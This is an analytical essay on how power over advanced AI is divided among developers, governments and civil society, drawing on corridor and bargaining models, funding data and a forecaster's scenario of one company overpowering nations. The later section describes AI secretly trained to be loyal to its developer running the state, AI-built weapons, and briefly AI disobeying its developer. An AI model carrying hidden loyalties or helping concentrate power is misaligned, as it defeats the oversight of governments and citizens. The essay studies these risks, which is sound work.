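# The balance of power among AI developers, governments and civil society as AI grows more capable

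## Who holds power over advanced AI, and what would a stable balance be?

The balance of power over advanced AI is how control is divided among the companies that build the most capable systems, the governments that make and enforce laws, and the citizens affected by both. Political theorists have long asked how a society can keep its rulers, its rich and its crowds from overpowering one another. AI reopens the question because a few companies make a technology that armies, agencies and employers all want, and because it improves within months while passing a law or holding an election takes years.

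Frontier developers ("developers" for short) are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the leading American ones. Governments include legislatures, agencies, armies and courts. Civil society is everyone else, including voters, workers, campaign groups, the press and universities. The groups overlap slightly. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, works for a developer but also belongs to civil society as a voter and perhaps as a whistleblower.

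### What each party can do to the others

Developers exercise power mainly by deciding which models to release, to whom and on what terms. They can also keep their strongest models for their own staff, a practice called internal deployment. Officials also depend on developers for knowledge. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal argues that the leading companies understand what they are building better than regulators do. A government may therefore miss a sudden jump in capability or a weakness that runs through its own systems. Segal adds that these companies could set technical standards before any legislature does, and could cut off a weaker state's access to models or computing power during a tax dispute.

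Governments draw their power over AI from law, money and force. They control exports of chips, buy AI for their own use, and can compel disclosure. California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Governments can also punish a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But few governments act as a unified body. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, records that the US Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and that in December the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

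Civil society has less money than AI developers or governments, and it has no police. Its members can still exert pressure: voters can dismiss a government, employees can quit or strike, customers can cancel, plaintiffs can sue, and reporters can publish. Most of these actions need help from a government or a developer. A lawsuit needs a court that will hear it and an official who will enforce the judgment, and a boycott needs a rival company to switch to. In August 2025, after a teenager's suicide that press reports linked to an AI companion, lawsuits against the makers of such products drew the attention of lawmakers and regulators. By October, California had enacted a law that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide.

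Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, sort levers like these into five kinds of power. They picture society as a three-way balance among people, the state and enterprises, in which each checks the others. With developers in the place of enterprises, their grid looks roughly like this:

| Kind of power | Developers | Governments | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic:** giving or withholding money, goods and work | Capital, prices, jobs, choice of customers | Taxes, subsidies, purchasing, market rules, export controls | Labour, consumer demand, new businesses |
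| **Epistemic:** control of data and information systems | Unreleased models, training data, test results, technical staff | Official statistics, research grants, disclosure rules | University research, open-source software, investigative reporting |
| **Narrative:** shaping opinion and behaviour | Marketing, the design of chatbots and platforms | Public statements, schools, media rules, censorship | The press, campaigns, the arts, social norms |
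| **Authoritative:** commands that people accept as legitimate | Contracts, terms of use, corporate governance | Legislation, courts, regulators | Votes, jury service, collective action |
| **Physical:** force, and control over access to places | Data centres, and the ability to switch a service off | Armies, police, control of infrastructure | Mass protest, civil resistance |

Every group holds some of each kind of power, but the amounts vary widely. Governments dominate in physical power, and developers are strongest in epistemic power, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues regard as a source of the other kinds. Whoever holds the data and knowledge gains an edge in markets, a say in which evidence policymakers see, and better intelligence for military targeting.

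The paper's main thesis is that some AI systems now form a fourth party, since banks, drivers and job applicants already adjust their behavior to what these systems decide. This is fair as a description, but seems premature as an answer to who can check whom. A bank's fraud-detection model can freeze an account without anyone's approval, but the bank chose to install it and a court can order the bank to change it. As long as that remains true, AI changes the strength of the three existing parties and need not count as another.

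Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assign universities and non-governmental organisations to whichever party funds them. Applied strictly, this rule would remove most organisations from civil society. It is more useful as a warning that a research group that depends on a developer's grants may hesitate to criticise the developer.

### How a frontier model is made, and why so few can make one

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model further with worked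 examples, human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check, until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. The developer then tests the model for safety and, if it decides to release the model, serves it to customers, which uses chips for every answer. Developers keep building larger models because performance has risen at a predictable rate with model size, data and computing power, a pattern they call scaling laws.

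The first barrier is chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google's own AI laboratory can use its parent's chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented, though both reportedly want to invest in their own computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI expects that their share may become much larger within a few years. For now, the companies that rent computing power to a developer have a hold over it that governments and citizens lack.

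Advanced AI is also expensive to develop. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reviews the company's filing to sell shares to the public, which gives the first close look at these costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, against revenue of $11.6 billion. It had signed seven contracts for future capacity worth a total of $630 billion, and it must pay for 70% of that whether or not it uses the machines. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A newcomer would need money on something like this scale before it had a product to sell. It would also need electricity. AI data centres now have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state draws at its peak.

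Expertise is harder to acquire quickly. Much of the knowledge needed to train a large model is held by people who have already done it, and most of them work for the leading companies. The United States has long drawn such people from abroad, but according to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since the 2010s. China, by Segal's account, trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers.

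### Public and private money

Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The gap is much wider in newer figures.

The best source on public funding is NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual accounts of the programme that coordinates federal computing research. It puts AI research across all agencies at about $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025. Excluding the War Department (formerly Defense) and its research agency DARPA leaves about $3.3 billion, which matches Segal's figure. With the same exclusions, the White House requested $2.2 billion for fiscal 2026, a third less. Final spending may well be higher, since NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more on such research than the request.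 Stanford HAI reports $285.9 billion of private American investment in 2025, about 86 times the $3.3 billion in public money for that year. The ratio in Segal's comparison, which did not take both figures for 2025, was about 33.

Capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the expected 2026 total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That is about $2.3 billion a day, more than the White House had requested for a year of non-defence AI research. The comparison is slightly unfair because the companies' total also includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Adding that total to the private investment figure would count some money twice, because AI companies pay part of what they raise from investors to the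 cloud companies as rent.

These figures show who pays for the development of AI, and therefore who decides what to develop, but they do not show that the American government is weaker than the companies. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the White House proposed a defence budget of that size in April 2026, about twice what the four companies plan to spend. The same proposal set aside $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and cut non-defence research by 10%. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that the money, pledged in July, will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while federal research funding as a whole is due to fall. Washington could afford to build far more of its own AI than it does, but so far it has preferred to buy from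 the companies, which leaves it dependent on them.

Other countries divide the work between the state and private companies differently. China had 85 public or part-public AI supercomputers in 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. But the largest American machines are private, and Segal estimates that, measured by performance, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in May 2025 and China 15%. Chinese private investment was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but according to Quartz, the *AI Index* cautions that this greatly understates total investment because much of the money comes from state funds.

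### What "stable" means

A stable balance of power can mean that the parties' relative strength stays the same, with companies growing no richer compared with the state and police no stronger compared with crowds. It can also mean that each party can still check the others, even if their relative strength has changed. Writers on AI often confuse the two, usually by treating a spending gap as proof that a check has disappeared.

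By the first meaning, the balance has already been lost, because the ratio has climbed from 33 to 86. Yet in the same period California passed its disclosure law and the Pentagon showed that it could hurt a developer badly. A group can also lose power while keeping its resources. Suppose a trade union keeps its members, its funds and its members' share of the wage bill, while the employer acquires machines that could do all the work during a strike. The union has the same resources as before, but its strikes no longer stop the work.

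This section therefore uses the second meaning of a stable balance, a division of power in which each party can still refuse, correct or replace the others after a shock, even if their relative strength has changed. The shock might be a war, an emergency decree, or one company's sudden lead in capability. A developer can refuse if it can turn down a government contract and stay in business. A court corrects an agency when it strikes down an order and the agency obeys. Voters can replace a government, and a government can replace a supplier if another is available. A developer should not be able to replace a government; its proper checks are refusal and the courts. The idea is close to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, the range in which state and society are both strong enough to check each other.

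Under this standard, a check counts only if its holder can use it. A regulator with the legal right to inspect a model but no staff who can interpret the results does not have much of a check. Relative strength is therefore still useful as evidence of who can use the checks they hold. Money is one indicator of strength, but whom lawmakers listen to may be a better one. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the present one, industry's share of the witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% to 37%, according to Stanford HAI. Government witnesses fell from 35% to 10% and academics from 26% to 15%. A mixed category that includes nonprofits grew from 26% to 38%, so Congress is probably still listening to civil society. But a smaller share of witnesses now are people who neither work for the industry nor campaign about it.

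A balance of power can also be predictable without being stable in the sense used here. Segal wants a "productive and predictable balance of power" between AI firms and the American state, and says that none exists. In China, by contrast, he sees the Communist Party as in command and its steady relations with technology firms as a competitive advantage. That arrangement may last for decades, but it is not a stable balance in this sense, because neither the firms nor the public can correct or replace the party.

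### Why failure could be hard to undo

Political balances have failed many times, and people have often restored them, though with great suffering. Balance returned when dictators died, soldiers refused to shoot, workers stopped the factories or foreign armies arrived. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that advanced AI could prevent such recoveries. If machines did the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would be less effective because the public would have no labour to withhold and could not match the state's force. A government that ran on AI systems could keep pursuing a leader's aims indefinitely after the leader died. If a single power came to dominate the world, no outside rival would be left to challenge it. Whoever gained such a position would have strong reasons to use AI to secure it, which would concentrate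 power further.

All of this depends on systems that can replace most human work, including that of soldiers. 80,000 Hours gives arguments that power will stay spread out anyway. The most useful capabilities may have a ceiling, and using AI to speed up AI research may give the leader only a small advantage. Electorates, the press and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from extreme concentration, and they will resist it if they can see it coming. Power is also fairly dispersed now, since no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%.

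These are good reasons to doubt that the worst case is likely, but weaker reasons to wait, because a party that has lost its checks on others must win them back without the leverage they provided. Acting early is also risky. 80,000 Hours also points out that closer government oversight of developers, which makes it harder for a company to seize power, can make it easier for an official to do so.

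## What makes a balance between state and society last or break?

The dilemma over government oversight of AI is a case of an older one, which Acemoglu and Robinson describe in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. A state needs enough strength to enforce laws, settle disputes and provide services, and society needs enough strength to stop the state from turning that power on its citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that overpowers society the despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and a state too weak to govern the absent Leviathan. In their account, liberty exists only between these two extremes.

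Staying in that range takes constant effort, because state and society both keep trying to gain power. A theory of the corridor therefore has to explain why they keep pace with each other in some cases but not in others.

### The contest in equations

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models the idea mathematically with two players, society and the elite that controls the state. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, written x for society and s for the state. The state's strength comes from things like tax offices, records and police. Society's strength is its ability to organise, whether for elections, strikes or protests. Both can invest to become stronger, and both lose strength at a steady rate δ unless they keep investing.

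The two sides compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The state wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ stands for luck, a random number that is usually near zero and favours neither side. If H is the probability distribution of σ, the state wins with probability H(s − x) and society with probability H(x − s).

How hard each side tries depends on how much a little extra strength would improve its chance of winning. That gain is h(x − s), where h is the density of σ. It is largest when the two sides are equally strong and shrinks as the gap widens, because a small addition is more likely to decide a close contest than a lopsided one. When the gap is wide, the weaker side gives up and the stronger side relaxes because it expects to win anyway. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the model, traces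 this "discouragement effect" to research on races between firms.

The model also makes it expensive to start from nothing. A government must train and pay tax collectors before it raises much money, and a protest movement must build trust and an organisation before it can fill a square. Below a threshold γ, each unit of investment therefore costs an extra γ − x for society, or γ − s for the state. Each side invests up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it gains, which gives two equations:

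dx/dt = max{ (c′ₓ)⁻¹[ h(x − s) − max(γₓ − x, 0) ], 0 } − δ

ds/dt = max{ (c′ₛ)⁻¹[ h(s − x) − max(γₛ − s, 0) ], 0 } − δ

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two strengths change. The square brackets contain the gain from extra strength minus the start-up penalty, which disappears above the threshold. The function (c′)⁻¹, the inverse of marginal cost, converts that net gain into the amount of investment worth making. The outer "max" rules out negative investment, and δ is the decay.

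Under modest assumptions about costs and luck, these equations have three stable long-run outcomes:

- **Inclusive state:** x = 1 and s = 1. Both sides reach full strength. This is the corridor.
- **Despotic state:** x = 0 and s lies between γₛ and 1. Society has lost all capacity to organise.
- **Weak state:** s = 0 and x lies between γₓ and 1. The Leviathan is absent.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Let h(z) = ½(1 + cos πz), and let both sides have a marginal cost of 0.3 + 2i for investment i, a threshold of 0.3 and a decay rate of 0.1. Above the threshold, each side's strength stays constant if the gap between them is exactly 0.5, grows if the gap is smaller and shrinks if it is larger. The table follows two countries before and after a new technology adds 0.2 to the state's strength.

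| Starting strength (society, state) | Long-run outcome | Start after the state gains 0.2 | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8 | Inclusive (1, 1) | 0.4, 1.0 | Despotic (0, 0.5) |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Weak (0.5, 0) | 0.8, 0.4 | Inclusive (1, 1) |

The same technology harms the first country and helps the second. Acemoglu and Robinson prove more generally that the effect of a shock depends on the balance it disturbs. So nobody can judge an AI system that makes government more effective without knowing how strong the country's citizens are. The state in the first country also ends up half as strong as it would have been in the corridor, because it no longer has a rival to keep up with.

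A shock can also move the boundaries between the three regions. In the 2017 version, Acemoglu and Robinson make a country's income depend on the strength of both state and society. If society's strength starts to add more to income, society invests more in it, and a country that was heading for the corridor can end up with a weak state instead.

### Patience and late starts

The basic model assumes that each generation ignores how its investments will affect the next. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve it for players who look ahead. All three outcomes remain possible if these players are impatient enough, but if they are patient enough, only the inclusive state lasts, because a society overpowered by the state would accept a few hard years of rebuilding to gain lasting influence.

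This result is encouraging, but it probably understates how durable despotism is. In the model, a defeated society can always recover by making a known amount of investment, and the state cannot increase the amount required. Real despots can make recovery harder by banning unions and arresting organisers. The people who would have to invest are also not always patient. A minister who expects to leave office in two years has little reason to spend money on inspectors who will be useful in ten.

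A variant in Acemoglu and Robinson's working paper may be closer to the situation with AI. Here the start-up cost depends on how far a side is behind its rival, and both sides begin with very little strength. Let z = x − s be the gap between them. Near equality it changes at the speed

dz/dt = 2z / c″(δ)

where c″(δ) measures how quickly extra investment becomes more expensive. A positive gap makes itself larger, so a small early lead grows exponentially and the corridor disappears for countries that start near zero. Few agencies and few citizens' groups can yet examine a frontier model in depth. If building that skill works as in this variant, whichever side starts slightly ahead could leave the other behind, even if both begin with good intentions.

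### Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

To support the theory, Acemoglu and Robinson compare three European countries that, they argue, started from similar conditions and ended in different regions of the model. In Prussia, taxes needed the consent of assemblies called Estates. In 1653 the Estates of Brandenburg granted the ruler, Frederick William, 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money through his own officials. Those officials were the start of a bureaucracy, and he was soon taxing without consent. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

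From 1291, Swiss communities swore oaths to defend one another, and they defeated Habsburg armies in 1315 and 1386. The threat of war pushed them to build common institutions, which their local assemblies were strong enough to control. In Montenegro, clans resisted every attempt to create a state. They revolted against a new tax in 1853, and a clansman killed the prince who had imposed it in 1860. War with the Ottomans encouraged the clans to cooperate, but not enough to form a government.

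The Prussian case is the most useful for thinking about AI. The Estates lost their power when they let the ruler build an administration that no longer needed them. Their formal right of consent did not prevent this. A legislature that lets an agency run on AI systems that only the agency and its supplier understand could be making a similar concession.

The comparison is a weak test of the theory because Acemoglu and Robinson chose the countries to illustrate it. Their evidence in this comparison for their most surprising claim, that balanced states become stronger than despotic ones, is tax revenue. They put Prussia's at 5% of national income in 1860 and Switzerland's at about 10%. But the recorded Swiss figure is 1.8%, which covers only the central government. They found no historical totals for the cantons, so they inferred the rest partly from the size of local taxes in 1965.

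### Three places where AI could upset the balance

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to push societies toward both sides of the corridor. A state with AGI could watch its citizens continuously and enforce rules at almost no cost, which leads to the despotic Leviathan. The path to the absent Leviathan begins if private groups adopt AGI faster than agencies do, because they could use it to hide money, invent identities and generate more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues look for these pressures at three levels of government.

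The lowest level is the single official's decision. Many laws are tolerable because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022, the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who regularly do it at empty junctions, where police can choose to ignore it. If AI detected and punished every breach, a law that people accept today could become oppressive even if its wording stayed the same. Better AI could also make enforcement fairer. The American tax authority audits many poor families because basic software can check their simple returns, and a more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. Human officials also bring loyalties and a conscience to their work, and Bullock and colleagues doubt that AI agents will reliably do the same.

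AGI risks centralising control within government agencies. Scholars of public administration call an organisation a "system-level bureaucracy" when software makes the decisions and few employees deal with the public. AGI could extend this form to work that now requires judgement, with one system running many copies of itself and sharing information among them. A handful of people could then direct the whole agency, unless someone deliberately designs in other points of control. In the contest model, this makes the state stronger while leaving fewer people inside it able to refuse an order.

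The third level is the democratic process, where AI could strengthen society. Some researchers propose "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that would express their views on far more questions than any person has time to study. Bullock and colleagues think an accurate twin could be a reasonable proxy, but they ask who would choose its training data and whether citizens would keep control of it. Anyone else who could adjust a twin would gain influence over the views expressed in that citizen's name. There is also little evidence so far that twins would work. In one study cited by Bullock and colleagues, language models represented voters fairly consistently on simple ballots with suitable voting rules, but representing a citizen in parliament would be much harder.

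Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how likely either Leviathan is, or how fast AI would have to spread to produce it. Their more important claim is that liberal institutions are "meta-stable", a term from physics for a condition that survives small disturbances but gives way to another after a large one. The inclusive state in the contest model is also meta-stable, since a country returns to it after a small shock but not after one that pushes it across the boundary.

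They also use "meta-stable" to mean that free institutions depend on historical and technological conditions that can change. They cite researchers who argue that factory work helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies then adapted to industrial society with social insurance and collective bargaining. On this view, free institutions lasted because people rebuilt them when conditions changed, so their survival so far doesn't guarantee that the existing versions will withstand AI. Much of the uncertainty is about whether states will continue to depend on their citizens' work.

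### Companies as a third power

Models with only two players, state and society, do not represent frontier developers well. Bullock and colleagues mostly put companies among the "non-state actors", alongside citizens' groups and criminals. In the contest model, a company that could defy the government would also count towards the strength of society. But a company's being private does not give citizens control over it. If a country had a weak state, powerful developers and powerless citizens, the model would class it with Montenegro, as a weak state with a strong society.

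A developer can also change sides, so the outcome depends on an alliance that neither the state nor society fully controls. In the first country in the table, society has a strength of 0.4 and the state 0.8. If a developer adds 0.2 to the state's strength, for example by selling it a surveillance system, the country slides into despotism. If the developer refuses and instead gives journalists and lawyers tools that add 0.2 to society's strength, the gap halves. The developer may also use both customers to increase its own power, which would start a third contest.

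Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes balance within each of three forces (government, business and civil society) from balance between them. Business is balanced when several companies compete. Government is balanced when courts, legislatures and regions can resist the executive, and civil society is balanced when no single movement or media owner speaks for everyone. Balance between the forces means that they can check one another.

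Forces can often balance each other because power is balanced within them. For example, a developer can challenge an official only if the courts are independent of that official. Acemoglu and Robinson cite related work by the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse on post-communist countries. Effective states emerged in Hungary and Poland, where parties competed, but not in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where one party dominated.

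A balance among rival groups in society does not guarantee a balance between society and the state. Montenegro's clans were rivals and still prevented a state from forming. Ten competing developers might all accept the same unlawful demand if they all depended on the same ministry's contracts. Competition between developers may also not last. Buterin argues that growing economies of scale favour the largest organisations.

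### Why a fast shift can break a bargain

The contest model explains why rivals stop keeping up, but not why they would fight when both could gain from a deal. Fearon studied this puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division should always leave both sides better off than fighting would. They may fail to agree on one because each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to bluff. Even when both sides know everything relevant, they may fail because the side gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it later, which is known as the commitment problem.

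Consider an illustrative dispute between a government and a developer over who controls a powerful AI system. Control is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. A fight would destroy a tenth of the value that remains, and the winner would take control for both periods. Today the government would win with probability 0.8, so it expects to gain

0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.44

from acting now. Suppose that the developer is improving so quickly that the government's chance will fall to 0.3 tomorrow. To keep the peace, the developer can give the government full control today, worth 1. Tomorrow, however, the developer will offer only what the government could then win by fighting, which is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.27, and the government acts now.

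Both could have done better by making a deal instead of fighting. If the government had full control today and half of it tomorrow, it would receive 1.5 and the developer 0.5, compared with 1.44 and 0.36 from a fight. But even if the developer offered this deal sincerely, by tomorrow it could keep 0.73 instead of 0.5, and nothing in the example forces it to honour the offer.

Suppose instead that the government's chance falls only to 0.7. Waiting can then bring the government 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and a bargain holds. A bargain is possible as long as the government's chance tomorrow is above about 0.49. That threshold would be lower, about 0.38, if the government still set the terms tomorrow, because it would then keep the savings from avoiding a fight.

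Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let player 1 be the rising side, M₁ and M₂ what each player could secure by fighting, B the total value at stake, and β the weight that the players give to the next period. Bargaining fails if

βM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting. In the first version of the example, with β = 1, the developer's prospects rise from 0.36 to 0.63, a shift of 0.27, while a fight would waste 0.20. Because the shift is larger than the saving, no promise the developer could be trusted to keep would be generous enough to prevent a fight.

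The speed of a shift can therefore matter as much as its direction. If the dispute continues indefinitely and both sides are very patient, Powell's condition for a fight becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the probability of winning from one period to the next and d is the share that a fight destroys. If d is 0.1, any change above about 0.11 per period leads to a fight. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in one period would lead to a fight, but if the same fall took five periods, at 0.1 each, the sides could strike a new bargain each time.

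A "period" here is the time between one chance to renegotiate and the next. If a law takes three years to revise, three years of AI progress count as a single shift. Reviewing licences, contracts and safety rules every few months would divide the same progress into smaller shifts, which could make an early confrontation less attractive without slowing the developer down.

History suggests that this mechanism usually works together with others. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had little reason to keep its word once it was stronger. In such cases the declining side fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept", even if it expects no attack. He adds that this fear probably did not cause the war by itself, but made German leaders more willing to risk one.

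Powell finds the same pattern when what the sides are disputing is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights, which give a military advantage to whoever holds them. The sides can continue to bargain if each concession shifts power only slightly, but a concession that shifts it a lot can make fighting preferable. Agreements about AI include both kinds of concession. A developer that lets an agency use a model through the developer's own servers can later cut off access. Once it has handed over a copy of the weights, it cannot take them back, so it has more reason to resist that demand from the start.

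### Where the theory fits developers badly

Fearon and Powell wrote about states, which have no court above them to enforce their promises, so their theory applies most directly to governments competing over AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies it to them and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

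In a country with working courts, a developer can sign a contract or accept a licence that a judge will enforce. This should ease the commitment problem when the developer is the rising side. It helps less when the government is rising, because a government can change the law, ignore a ruling or declare an emergency. A developer that expects to lose its independence might then act early, perhaps by publishing its model or moving staff abroad. Fearon notes that even without a court, the rising side can remedy the problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength.

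The example also assumes that each side acts as one person and knows the odds. A president, a defence ministry and a legislature may want different things from the same company. Powell shows that leaders may choose a fight that is bad for their country if victory improves their own chance of staying in power. Nor does anyone know the odds precisely. A developer may use its strongest models only internally, where officials cannot easily judge them, so a government could attack because it overestimates the coming shift in power or wait too long because it underestimates it. Disclosure would reduce these mistakes but would not solve the commitment problem. An accurate report that the government is about to lose its advantage could even persuade it to attack.

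Finally, a fight may destroy far more than a tenth of the value. A government that seizes a developer may lose the researchers who know how to build the next model, whereas a seized mine still has its ore. In the example, once a fight destroys more than about 23% of the value, the government does better to wait, even if its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Researchers who would resign after a seizure therefore give their employer some protection, as long as the work still depends on them.

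## Could one developer become stronger than its government?

The people who build frontier models protect their employer, because a government that seized the company might lose them. That protection would weaken if AI took over most of the research. But the developer would then be improving faster than ever, and before long it might have little reason to fear the government. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), sets out how this could happen. Her argument has four steps:

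1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed it up greatly.
2. A developer that is a few months ahead at that point soon has AI far more powerful than any rival's.
3. Human institutions and weaker AI systems cannot defend against the leader's AI, so defence requires that same AI.
4. The police and the army therefore depend on one company, even for protection against that company.

Cotra compares AI to cars, which the police have to drive once criminals do. AI can already find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to repair them in time. She expects the same in other fields. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud by AI, and police may need drones to stop assassinations by drone. A government that distrusts one supplier can turn to another while several companies sell AI of similar strength, but not once a single company is far ahead.

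The leading company could then train its AI to put the company first and sell it to the government, so that AI secretly loyal to the company would in effect run the state. Or it could keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. Cotra also worries about AI that disobeys its developer, but the danger here comes from AI that does what the company wants.

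The conclusion depends on all four steps being true. Someone who gave each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 13% chance. Cotra gives no such figures, but she sees a "good chance" that a lead of a few months would become a vast one, and she finds the weapons scenario plausible. Both outcomes depend on how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.

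### How a lead of three months grows

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI made research ten times faster, the same three-month lead would amount to 2.5 years of progress at today's pace.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, scores 158, a gain of about one point a month. At that pace, a three-month lead equals three points, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, which came out in the same month. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty points, the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.7 of April 2026.

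The leader gets this full advantage only if the fast period lasts. Suppose research runs at ten times today's pace for one month, then hits a limit, such as a chip shortage, and returns to normal. The lead peaks at one year's progress, with 0.83 years from the fast month and 0.17 from two ordinary ones. Two months later the rival enters its own fast month, and by the end of it the lead is back to 0.25 years. A short acceleration would therefore give the leader a few months of great superiority. It would matter in the long run only if the leader used that time to do something its rival could not later undo.

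The calculation also assumes that the rival cannot use the leader's AI. If the leader sells its best model, the rival can buy it and speed up its own research, which is one reason Cotra wants developers to sell any model they use internally.

### Growth that favours the largest

Buterin's argument from economies of scale raises a similar worry without assuming any sudden acceleration. If a party with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead keeps growing even while everyone else grows too.

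A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. Let x be a developer's size, measured for example by its computing power, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = k·xᵖ

where k is a constant and p stands for the returns to scale. If p is 1, a developer that is twice as large adds twice as much, and the lead stays the same. If p is 1.5, it adds 2.8 times as much. The solution for p = 1.5 is

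1/√x(t) = 1/√x(0) − kt/2

If the smaller developer starts at 1 and the larger at 2, the larger one's lead grows from 2:1 to 5.8:1 by the time the smaller one reaches 4. Over that time, the smaller one's value of 1/√x falls from 1 to 0.5, so kt/2 is 0.5. The larger one's value falls by the same 0.5, from 0.707 to 0.207, so it has grown to 23.3.

| Returns to scale (p) | Lead at the start | When the smaller has doubled | When the smaller has quadrupled |
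|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2:1 | 1.7:1 | 1.5:1 |
| 1 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| 1.5 | 2:1 | 2.9:1 | 5.8:1 |

The value of 1.5 is only an illustration. Under the equation, the larger developer becomes infinitely big by the time the smaller one has grown about twelvefold, so a shortage of chips, electricity or customers would have to slow its growth before then.

Buterin also describes two forces that have held back the largest organisations in the past. Big organisations become clumsy, and their knowledge spreads as employees change jobs and competitors copy them. AI could weaken both forces. Many copies of one model may be easier to coordinate than thousands of employees, and replacing employees with copies would leave fewer people who could take their knowledge to a rival.

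### How close the rivals are

So far, neither kind of runaway lead has appeared. In April 2026, OpenAI's best released model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with 156.6 for Google's best (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 156.2 for Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4.7) and 155.1 for Meta's (Muse Spark). The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. At a rate of progress of one point a month, OpenAI was about three months ahead of Anthropic, which fits Cotra's judgement that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years.

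Spending on computing shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. It is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If both rates held, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would take nearly two and a half years to double. Ownership of chips is more concentrated. Five companies own most of them, and one of the five, Google, is also a frontier developer, so it could pull ahead without first persuading another company to rent it more machines.

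Customers can also switch developers. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, so a business that dislikes one company's terms can use the other's model. As long as that is true, having a large share of business customers earns a developer money but gives it little power to dictate terms. That share would give it much more power if its model could do valuable work that no other model could.

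Another test is how far a developer's models are ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lead, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the British government's AI Security Institute.

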